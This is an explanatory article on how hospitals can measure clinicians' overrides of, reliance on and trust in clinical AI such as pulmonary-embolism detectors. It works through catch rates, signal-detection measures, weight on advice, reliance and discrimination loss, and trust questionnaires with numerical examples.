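# Measuring how clinicians override and trust AI over time

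## What overrides, reliance and calibrated trust are

Clinical AI systems read scans, estimate risks and suggest treatments, but a clinician usually decides whether to follow their recommendations. A system's effect on patients therefore depends on both its accuracy and its users' habits, which can change after a hospital starts using it. Psychologists and engineers who study automation have terms for distinguishing concepts that people often treat as the same in everyday speech.

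*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how one large academic health system uses an AI platform to help detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. A doctor who suspects an embolism, for example in a patient who arrives short of breath, orders a CT scan with contrast dye. The platform analyses the scan as it enters the radiologists' queue and classifies it as showing an embolism or not. If it detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. A radiologist then goes through hundreds of cross-sectional images and signs a report that either agrees with the platform's classification or does not.

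An *override* is a clinician's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, whether or not the clinician records a reason. Here, the radiologist overrides the AI when the report disagrees with it, either by dismissing an orange alert or by identifying a clot on a scan with a grey marker. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that clinicians override in a given period. Radiologists in this health system agreed with 84% of the positive results and 97% of the negative ones, so the override rates were 16% and 3%.

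An override can be correct, because clinicians may have information that the AI lacks. This possibility is the starting point for the experiment with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). To judge an override, somebody has to establish whether the patient really had a clot. The best available determination of the right answer is called the *reference standard*, and both the AI and the radiologist are judged against it.

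*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation. If the orange alert was wrong and the radiologist reports a clot anyway, the patient may take blood thinners unnecessarily. *Under-reliance* is overriding a right recommendation. If the alert was right and the radiologist dismisses it, the patient may go home with an untreated clot. The same definitions apply to grey markers, but the harms are reversed, so over-reliance results in a missed clot and under-reliance results in unnecessary treatment.

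*Reliance* on its own is the neutral word for what clinicians do with a recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. It also warns against inferring reliance from agreement alone, because two parties can agree without either influencing the other. This applies to the trade-press report *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), in which AI and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health. Most scans of this kind show no clot, and the radiologists would presumably have read most of them the same way without the AI.

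*Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Hospital logs record only behaviour, so they don't show trust directly.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse*, and neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. People who misuse automation may fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. According to the paper, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine.

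Their cases, and those of the researchers who followed them, came from transport and industry. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI relies on heavily, illustrates misplaced trust with pilots who failed to take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. Its example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

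These terms don't fit medicine perfectly. Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as voluntarily switching a machine on or off, but a radiologist in the embolism case has no such choice because the platform processes every scan. Misuse and disuse therefore occur on individual scans, as over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as either on or off is a simplification.

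Breast screening offers a possible case of disuse in a clinic. In a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI could each flag a mammogram for a consensus discussion, which decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the readers were less inclined to recall a woman when the flag came from the AI than from a fellow radiologist. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that recalls that began with the AI had an 85% higher positive predictive value (the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer). The readers may have given the AI's flags too little weight. But the predictive value would also be high if the panel recalled only the most worrying of the AI's cases, so the figure alone does not prove that the panel sent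 women with cancer home.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Their account of when trust is appropriate has three parts.

*Calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts the automation and how capable it is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, which Lee and See expect to lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of capability, which leads to disuse. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), a conference abstract, compares an embolism model's performance in hospital use with the figures behind its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sensitivity, the share of scans with a clot that the model flags, was 93.0% at clearance and 80.3% in use. Specificity, the share of clot-free scans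 that it leaves unflagged, was 93.7% at clearance and 98.0% in use. A radiologist who based her expectations on the clearance figures would have trusted the model's negative results too much and its positive results slightly too little.

*Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system that was nearly always right starts getting one scan in three wrong, and a clinician's trust in it falls only from 8 to 7.5 out of 10, her trust has poor resolution because a large change in capability produced only a small change in trust.

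*Specificity*, in Lee and See's sense, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment, and is unrelated to the statistic of the same name. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function according to its own record. For example, the same conference abstract reports a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 90.3% for a second cleared model, which detects bleeding inside the skull. This model missed fewer true cases than the embolism model but raised more false alarms, so a radiologist working with both has reason to treat their alerts differently. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes from moment to moment, such as in the week after a faulty update, and low when it reflects only the long-run record.

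Calibration is of little use without the other two parts. If a system is right on 90 scans in 100, and a radiologist trusts it to exactly that degree on every scan, her trust matches the system's overall reliability but doesn't help her find the ten errors. *Calibrated trust*, in the full sense, therefore has to match reliability on each type of case as well as overall.

Later writers do not all use these words the same way. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) use "overtrust" to mean relying when one should not, whereas Lee and See use it to mean the attitude behind that act. Visser, Peters and colleagues also propose that distrust is a separate dimension from trust, not just a low level of it. A radiologist could then expect the AI to help while watching it for errors. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested this idea.

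### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs about a system and leads to an intention to rely on it. That intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow, and often they do not. Operators may trust a machine and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Time pressure can also have the opposite effect: a radiologist who doubts an alert may accept it because she does not have the ten minutes needed to check it properly. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

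Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. If clinicians become less sure of their own judgement, they can therefore rely more on AI even when their trust in it has not changed.

Fear of liability could have similar effects. A radiologist who thinks an alert is wrong might still report a possible clot, because a lawyer could later find the alert in the log. A colleague who trusts the AI completely might re-read every negative scan, because she signs the report. The override rate would not reflect what either clinician thinks of the system.

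Three more terms describe how reliance goes wrong over time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving many of them, often irrelevant ones. *Loss of unaided skill* is a decline, through lack of practice, in how well clinicians do the task without the AI. It matters for reliance because a clinician who can no longer read a scan alone is less able to catch the AI's errors.

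In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual framework without new data, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose a separate term, "AI omission trust", for when clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance, whatever the system's miss rate. In their thought experiment, an AI detects 95% of lung nodules, and radiologists must write down their own assessment before they see what the AI has flagged. This rule guards against automation bias on flagged scans, but it isn't triggered when the AI misses a nodule, and the hospital will record the miss as the radiologist's alone. The argument assumes that the rule covers only flagged scans. A hospital could require an independent reading of every scan, but it would then lose some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

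### Three things that can change after approval

*Single-point certification* is approval by a regulator, accreditor or hospital based on evidence gathered once, before or at the start of use.

After that point, the system, the patients and the clinicians' response can all change, and any of these changes can affect the override rate. Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI "just another innovation"?*, distinguish "locked" AI, whose internal parameters stay fixed after deployment, from adaptive AI, which developers keep updating. They argue that shifts in populations, workflows or data quality can degrade a locked system too. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) calls this decline "AI aging" and notes that it can go unnoticed when it is slow and nobody monitors performance.

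A change in the AI's performance can raise the override rate even if readers judge exactly as before. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (De Vries and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of women a breast-screening AI would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines that supplied its images. The study didn't measure readers' responses. But few women in a screening programme have cancer, so nearly all the extra recalls must have been false alarms, and readers applying the same judgement would have overridden the AI far more often. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* gives a more direct figure for embolism, though the figure comes from a summary on the website of Aidoc, a company that sells such software. When the AI's specificity fell by 2–3%, discrepancies between the AI and the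 radiologists' reports rose to two to three times their previous number. The effect was this large because about nine in ten scans showed no clot, so each percentage point of specificity lost added almost one false alarm per hundred scans, and there had been only about three discrepancies per hundred before the fall.

A change in the patients can change the override rate even when the AI and the radiologist stay the same. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, the pooled figures that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues quote for embolism detection, and the radiologist is always right. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the AI flags 176 of them and 112 of the 800 without one, so the radiologist overrides 112 of 288 alerts, or 39%. If outpatient clinics then start to send scans too, and only 100 patients in 1,000 have a clot, the AI flags 88 of them and 126 of the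 other 900, so the radiologist overrides 126 of 214 alerts, or 59%. The override rate across all 1,000 scans, including negative results, barely changes, from 13.6% to 13.8%, so it matters a great deal which recommendations are counted. Both alert override rates are well above the 16% average for radiologists in the health system described above, but the rate would rise in the same way for any detector that raises false alarms. New patients can also be harder for the AI to read. *Beyond FDA Clearance* found that the embolism model's sensitivity was lowest in outpatients, at 77.5%, with a wide margin of error.

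Radiologists rejected 30% of the embolism platform's positive results in their first year using it and 12% by the second. If the alerts were equally good in both years and the scans were similar, this is *reliance drift*, a change over time in how clinicians respond to recommendations of the same quality on similar cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The radiologists may have learned to give the alerts more credit after seeing which flagged patients really had clots, or they may have developed automation bias. Other changes may also have affected the rejection rate. The vendor improved the interface during the study, and the rollout, from August 2019 to July 2022, included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors probably sent a different mix of patients for chest scans.

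## Formulas for reliance, and what the override rate leaves out

The fall in dismissed embolism alerts doesn't show whether radiologists were dismissing fewer false alarms or fewer real clots. To find out, a hospital also needs to measure the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override, and the *false override rate*, which is the share of correct recommendations that they override. Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, and under-reliance raises the false override rate.

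The override rate is a weighted average of the two. If an AI is right in 90% of cases, clinicians can make a false override in those 90% and a catch in the other 10%. Multiplying each share by the rate that applies to it, and adding the results, gives:

> override rate = (share of right advice × false override rate) + (share of wrong advice × catch rate)

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call the two products wrong overriding and correct overriding. They assume a binary task, such as clot or no clot, in which rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. The final decision is then wrong whenever a clinician overrides right advice or accepts wrong advice:

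> team error = (share of right advice × false override rate) + (share of wrong advice × (1 − catch rate))

With more than two possible answers, a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and replace it with another, so the real error rate would be higher than this formula gives.

### The same override rate with more errors

Suppose an AI advises on 2,000 cases in each of two periods and is right on 1,800 each time. Only the clinicians' responses change.

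| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 200 | 120 (catch rate 60%) | 57 (catch rate 28.5%) |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 1,800 | 90 (false override rate 5%) | 153 (false override rate 8.5%) |
| All overrides | 210 (10.5%) | 210 (10.5%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 170 (8.5%) | 296 (14.8%) |

The override rate is 10.5% in both periods, but the team makes nearly 75% more errors in the later period. Most of the early overrides correct the AI, while almost three in four of the later ones replace a right answer with a wrong one.

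The two changes cancel out because the AI's advice is right nine times as often as it is wrong. A rise of one percentage point in the false override rate therefore adds as many overrides as a fall of nine points in the catch rate removes. Here, a 3.5-point rise in the false override rate offset a 31.5-point fall in the catch rate, so the override rate stayed the same. The more accurate the AI, the less the override rate depends on whether clinicians catch its errors.

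The same override rate can therefore lead to very different results. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on seven decisions out of ten. A person who overrides three of the ten can end up with anywhere from four to ten right answers, depending on which three they override. In the 2,000 cases above, the team's error rate with 210 overrides could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%.

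The AI alone would have been wrong 10% of the time. Clinicians improve on that only if they make more correct overrides than false ones, as they did at first (120 against 90) but not later (57 against 153). In the later period, accepting every recommendation would have led to fewer errors. This is also why Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a change by accuracy alone. A memo telling these clinicians never to override would lower the error rate from 14.8% to 10%, but the catch rate would fall to zero.

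### When the AI changes and the clinicians do not

Suppose instead that the catch rate stays at 60% and the false override rate at 5%, but an update raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95%. The override rate falls from 10.5% to 7.75% because there is less wrong advice to override. Team error falls too, from 8.5% to 6.75%.

If the AI instead stays at 90% accuracy and the false override rate at 5%, but the catch rate halves to 30%, the override rate falls to 7.5%, almost the same as after the successful update, while team error rises to 11.5%. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether the AI had improved or clinicians were catching half as many of its errors.

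The formula also shows roughly how much the embolism alerts would have had to improve for that improvement alone to explain the fall in dismissals from 30% to 12%. If radiologists had a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% throughout, the share of alerts that were right would have had to rise from about 55% to 87%. If they had judged every alert correctly, the share would have had to rise from 70% to 88%. A better detector or a different mix of patients could have produced such a rise.

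Tracking the AI's accuracy separately helps, but it still leaves one equation with two unknowns. Estimating either rate requires finding out which recommendations were right, at least for a sample of cases. The catch rate is harder to estimate because, in this example, only one case in ten can be used to measure it.

### Overrides as signal detection

A fall in the catch rate can mean that clinicians have become worse at spotting bad advice, or that they now want stronger grounds before rejecting any advice. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. Here the signal is that the advice is wrong, so a catch is a hit and a false override is a false alarm.

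In the model, each recommendation leaves the clinician with some doubt. The amount varies from case to case, but it is higher on average when the advice is wrong. Doubt about right advice and doubt about wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves, which are equally wide in the basic version of the model. The clinician overrides the recommendation whenever doubt passes a threshold.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, its unit is the standard deviation, and a d′ of zero means no ability to tell signal from noise. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The formulas are:

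> d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)
>
> c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. In the example, d′ falls from about 1.90 to 0.80, and c rises from about 0.70 to 0.97.

The fall in d′ means that clinicians have become much worse at telling wrong advice from right. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that the curves are bell-shaped. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, uses an alternative called A′, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the example, A′ also falls, from about 0.87 to 0.73.

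The value of c rose even though clinicians overrode advice exactly as often as before. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moved when the curves moved closer together. The threshold fell from 1.64 to 1.37 when measured from the centre of the curve for right advice, which is why clinicians overrode more right advice. The rise in c is easier to misread because a positive c means that clinicians lean towards accepting advice, so a higher c suggests that they have become more accepting. Anyone who reports c should therefore also report d′, to show whether the curves have moved.

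Nor is a positive c a fault in itself. When most advice is right, some lean towards accepting it is sensible. How far to lean depends on how often the advice is right and what each mistake costs:

> best c = ln(odds that the advice is right × cost of a false override ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice) ÷ d′

At first the odds are 9 to 1. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is about 1.16, so these clinicians, whose c was 0.70, were overriding slightly too readily. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as harmful, the best c is 0, and they were not overriding readily enough. We can't tell from the override log which case applies, because it doesn't record how harmful each mistake is.

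The best threshold also differs between alerts and negative results. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which treats the condition as the signal, shows that a person should be readier to report a signal when the system has flagged one than when it has not. The embolism detector in the earlier calculation, with 200 clots in 1,000 scans, was wrong on 39% of its orange alerts but 3% of its grey markers. A radiologist should therefore need much less doubt to override an alert than a grey marker. A hospital should calculate d′ and c separately for alerts and grey markers, because pooled values describe neither.

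Published figures can be hard to compare because papers differ in what they treat as the signal and which cases they count. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Treating correct rather than incorrect advice as the signal leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. But the paper also counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, which changes both d′ and c.

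The other choice is how to handle perfect scores, because if clinicians catch every error, z is infinite and d′ has no usable value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on telling AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction for rates of 0 or 1, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances. With this correction, a clinician who catches 10 errors out of 10 gets a catch rate of 95.5%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 gets 99.5%. If their false override rates are the same, the second clinician's d′ is about 0.9 higher only because she saw more cases. Comparing a quiet month with a busy one could therefore show a change in sensitivity when there was none.

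### What the clinician thought first

Even the catch rate combines two abilities, because to catch an error a radiologist has to read the scan correctly and then stick to her reading when the AI contradicts it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They count only cases where the first decision and the advice disagree, since agreement alone does not show reliance, and where one of the two is right.

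*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on each.

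A first judgement makes it possible to split the earlier rates further. If clinicians never abandon a judgement that the AI confirms, then in a binary task:

> catch rate = unaided accuracy where the AI is wrong × relative self-reliance
>
> false override rate = unaided error where the AI is right × (1 − relative AI reliance)

Suppose that at first the clinicians in the example would have been right on their own in 80% of cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the 200 cases where the AI was wrong, they started with the right answer 160 times and kept it 120 times, so their relative self-reliance was 75%. In the 1,800 cases where the AI was right, they started with the wrong answer 360 times and switched to the right one 270 times, so their relative AI reliance was also 75%.

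The later figures could have come about in at least two ways. Unaided accuracy might have stayed at 80% while relative self-reliance fell to about 36% and relative AI reliance to 57.5%. In that case, the clinicians can still read the scans but have become worse at judging when to defer to the AI. Alternatively, both reliance measures might have stayed at 75% while unaided accuracy fell to 38% on the cases the AI got wrong and 66% on the rest. Then the clinicians respond to disagreement with the AI as before but have lost much of their own skill. Both explanations produce the same catch rate, false override rate and d′. The hospital might try to fix the first problem by changing how the AI presents its advice, and the second by having clinicians practise without the AI.

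Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and half the group also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer. Without this explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. With it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05, at the edge of statistical significance), while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69.5%.

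The study's reliance figures are weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that is usually right. The researchers read the low relative AI reliance as a sign of serious under-reliance, but they had chosen the reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate in general, was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so anyone who noticed how often the AI was wrong had good reason to be slow to change their mind.

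The embolism platform marks a scan before the radiologist opens it, so there is no first judgement to record. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions work this way, and that people who commit to an answer may anchor on it. A hospital could require radiologists to read the scan first, but this might change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which interventions such as making people decide before seeing the AI reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The hospital might therefore measure higher relative self-reliance than its radiologists show in ordinary work.

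Researchers can sometimes use a control group instead of individual first judgements. *Beyond AI advice* compares the average decision of people who worked without AI with that of people who saw its advice. If 40% of radiologists report a clot on a scan without AI and 70% do so after an alert, about half of those who would have disagreed with the alert appear to have followed it. This is an average for the scan, so it doesn't show which radiologists changed their minds or whether any moved the other way.

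### Weight on advice

Some recommendations are numbers, such as a drug dose or a patient's risk of stroke. Clinicians can then go part of the way towards the AI's figure, and *weight on advice* measures how far they go:

> weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A cardiologist puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 30% and settles on 15%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it entirely. Many researchers take absolute values in the formula, which hides moves away from the advice. If the cardiologist had gone down to 5% instead, the absolute version would still give 0.25, while the signed version would give −0.25.

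The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the cardiologist starts at 29% and ends at 31%, her weight on the AI's 30% is 2, although she has barely changed her estimate.

The right weight on the AI depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI each are. If their errors are independent and neither is biased, the best weight is the doctor's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That is 0.5 if they are equally accurate and 0.8 if the AI's typical error is half the doctor's. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 over time could therefore be growing over-reliance or a sensible response to a better model.

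### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Experiments on AI advice often seem to support opposite conclusions. Teams of a person and an AI tend to do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace the contradiction to a definition of reliance that mixes how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

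Their reliance level is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself, and who always chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. Four scores follow, which can be plain accuracy or can give more weight to costlier mistakes:

- the *baseline*, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person;
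- the *benchmark*, which is the ideal decision-maker's score;
- the *mis-reliant benchmark*, which is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may pick the cases;
- the real person's score.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together. *Reliance loss* is the drop from the benchmark to the mis-reliant benchmark, and *discrimination loss* is the further drop to the actual score. Guo and colleagues express both as fractions of that maximum gain.

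In the version of the running example where unaided accuracy stays at 80%, the clinicians and the AI initially disagree on 520 of the 2,000 cases, and the AI is right on 360 of those. Always following the AI gives a baseline accuracy of 90%. An ideal decision-maker who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 98%, so the possible gain is 8 percentage points.

In both periods, the clinicians follow the AI in 310 of the 520 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it 310 times would reach 95.5% accuracy, so the reliance loss is 2.5 points, or 31% of the possible gain, in each period. The clinicians' actual accuracy falls from 91.5% to 85.2%, which raises discrimination loss from 50% of the possible gain to 129%. The loss can exceed 100% because the team has fallen below the baseline. The entire decline comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so telling these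 clinicians to trust it more or less would not address the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. In another reanalysis, of a task with fake hotel reviews, people told the AI's accuracy and people shown a heat map of influential words had similar reliance loss, but those told the accuracy had lower discrimination loss.

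These results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. The example above assumes she can settle every disagreement, which sets the benchmark too high because some scans are ambiguous to everybody. Guo and colleagues treat this version as an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and allowing her only one policy per group, and they report that their conclusions held under both. To use the calculation, a hospital would also have to put a value on each outcome, including a missed clot and an unnecessary course of blood thinners.

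### How studies use these measures

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, published between 2020 and 2025, and found three competing approaches. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which measures whether people's final decisions follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a "dominance" view, which measures whether the AI's influence on a person was beneficial or harmful.

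The same event can get contradictory labels. If a person starts with the wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the person and the AI are both wrong from the start and the person doesn't change their answer, this is over-reliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

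Formulas with the same name also have different denominators. In the early period of the running example, clinicians accepted 80 of the 200 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 40%. They started with the right answer in 160 of those 200 cases and gave it up in 40, which gives a rate of 25%. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as those 40 cases divided by all 520 initial disagreements, which gives 7.7%. This last rate would fall to 4.3% if the AI became right in 95% of cases and clinicians behaved exactly as before, so it is a poor choice for tracking their habits.

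Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of the final decision, which was the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Twenty asked people to decide before seeing the AI's output, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of the evidence comes from conditions unlike those of a radiologist working through a queue of scans the AI has already marked. Raees and Papangelis also found that most of the metrics measure each interaction in isolation, and that few researchers had studied how reliance develops over time.

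None of these measures works well for AI-written text, such as a draft report, because clinicians can edit it instead of accepting or rejecting it. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, 34 people wrote customer-support dialogues with help from a language model. Some had already written a correct answer and added the model's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. Someone analyzing a log could count this as an acceptance or an override, but neither label would be accurate.

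Of the measures above, only the override rate can usually come from routine records alone.

| Measure | Data it needs | Whether routine records hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The recommendation and the final decision | Yes, if the system logs its recommendations |
| Catch rate and false override rate | The recommendation, the final decision and a reference standard | Only for cases where somebody later establishes the right answer |
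| Team error | The final decision and a reference standard | Only for cases where somebody later establishes the right answer |
| Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) | The catch rate and false override rate, preferably for each type of output | Only for cases where somebody later establishes the right answer |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | A first judgement made before seeing the AI, the recommendation, the final decision and a reference standard | Rarely, because most systems show their output before or during the clinician's reading |
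| Weight on advice | Numerical first, AI and final estimates, plus the true value to judge whether the weight was appropriate | Rarely, because clinicians seldom record a first estimate |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | A first judgement, the recommendation, the final decision, a reference standard, details of the case and a value for each outcome | No, because they lack first judgements and agreed values for outcomes |

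## Trust ratings and experiments across repeated cases

The measures described so far concern what clinicians do. To find out what they think of a system, researchers usually give them a questionnaire with a scale for each question, such as 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("completely"). The trust score is the average of the answers.

Most questionnaires ask about the same attitude in several ways, because people can misread any one question or answer it carelessly. Researchers then check whether the answers go together, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it is:

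> α = (number of questions × average correlation between them) ÷ (1 + (number of questions − 1) × average correlation)

An alpha of 0 means that the answers are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.

Many studies give the questionnaire only once. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Three quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% said they would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. If a hospital combined these answers into one trust score, the score would depend on its mix of patients. If the share of critically ill patients on a ward rose from 20% to 60%, and the rest were stable, average trust would fall from 69% to 56% without any clinician changing their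 mind. The clinicians were also judging imagined situations, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in their clinical work.

Researchers who track trust over time have to ask about it repeatedly, so long questionnaires are a poor fit. A widely used scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has 12 items, so a clinician who filled it in after each of 21 cases would give 252 answers. She would probably start repeating her previous answers to finish faster. Being asked so often whether the AI is trustworthy might also make her more suspicious of it than she would be at work.

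In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked participants only three questions after each case: how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 across the 21 cases. With three questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between them. Twelve questions that correlated equally well would have an alpha of 0.96, so the nine extra questions would add little precision.

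A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure trust. One question is about a belief, one about an attitude and one about an intention, which Lee and See treat as distinct. People who answer all three on one screen may also rush and give them similar scores. And 21% of the scores were at the top or bottom of the scale. A person who already gives the AI 7 out of 7 can't report trusting it more.

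### Turning ratings into calibration

A trust score says nothing about calibration until somebody compares it with how reliable the AI is. One way is to plot trust against reliability for different types of case and measure the slope of the line:

> slope = change in trust ÷ change in actual reliability

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of inpatient scans and 75% of outpatient scans, and a radiologist expects it to be right on 87% and 83%. If she reads equal numbers of each, her average expectation of 85% is correct. But her expectations differ by only 4 points between the two groups, while the AI's accuracy differs by 20, so the slope of her trust against its accuracy is 0.2. Perfect calibration requires a slope of 1 as well as a correct average. In Lee and See's terms, she has good calibration overall and poor resolution.

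The calculation works because she stated her trust as a percentage of right answers. A rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any such percentage. Researchers can still compare slopes from year to year on the same scale, but they cannot say which slope would be ideal. They can avoid this problem by asking clinicians, "How many of the next ten recommendations do you expect to be right?"

For a single case, the recommendation is either right or wrong, so the slope is the difference between average trust in right advice and in wrong advice. An alternative that doesn't depend on the rating units is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong scores 50%.

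The *area under the trust curve* summarises a sequence of ratings as the area beneath a plot of trust after each case. Dividing the area by the length of the sequence gives average trust, which is easy to compare between people or systems but doesn't show the direction of change. A clinician whose trust climbs steadily from 40 to 80 has the same area as one whose trust falls steadily from 80 to 40. If the AI is right 60% of the time throughout, both clinicians' average trust matches its reliability, although each is 20 points off at the start and end. To measure calibration, the researcher should average the absolute gap between trust and reliability over the sequence, which is 10 points for both clinicians.

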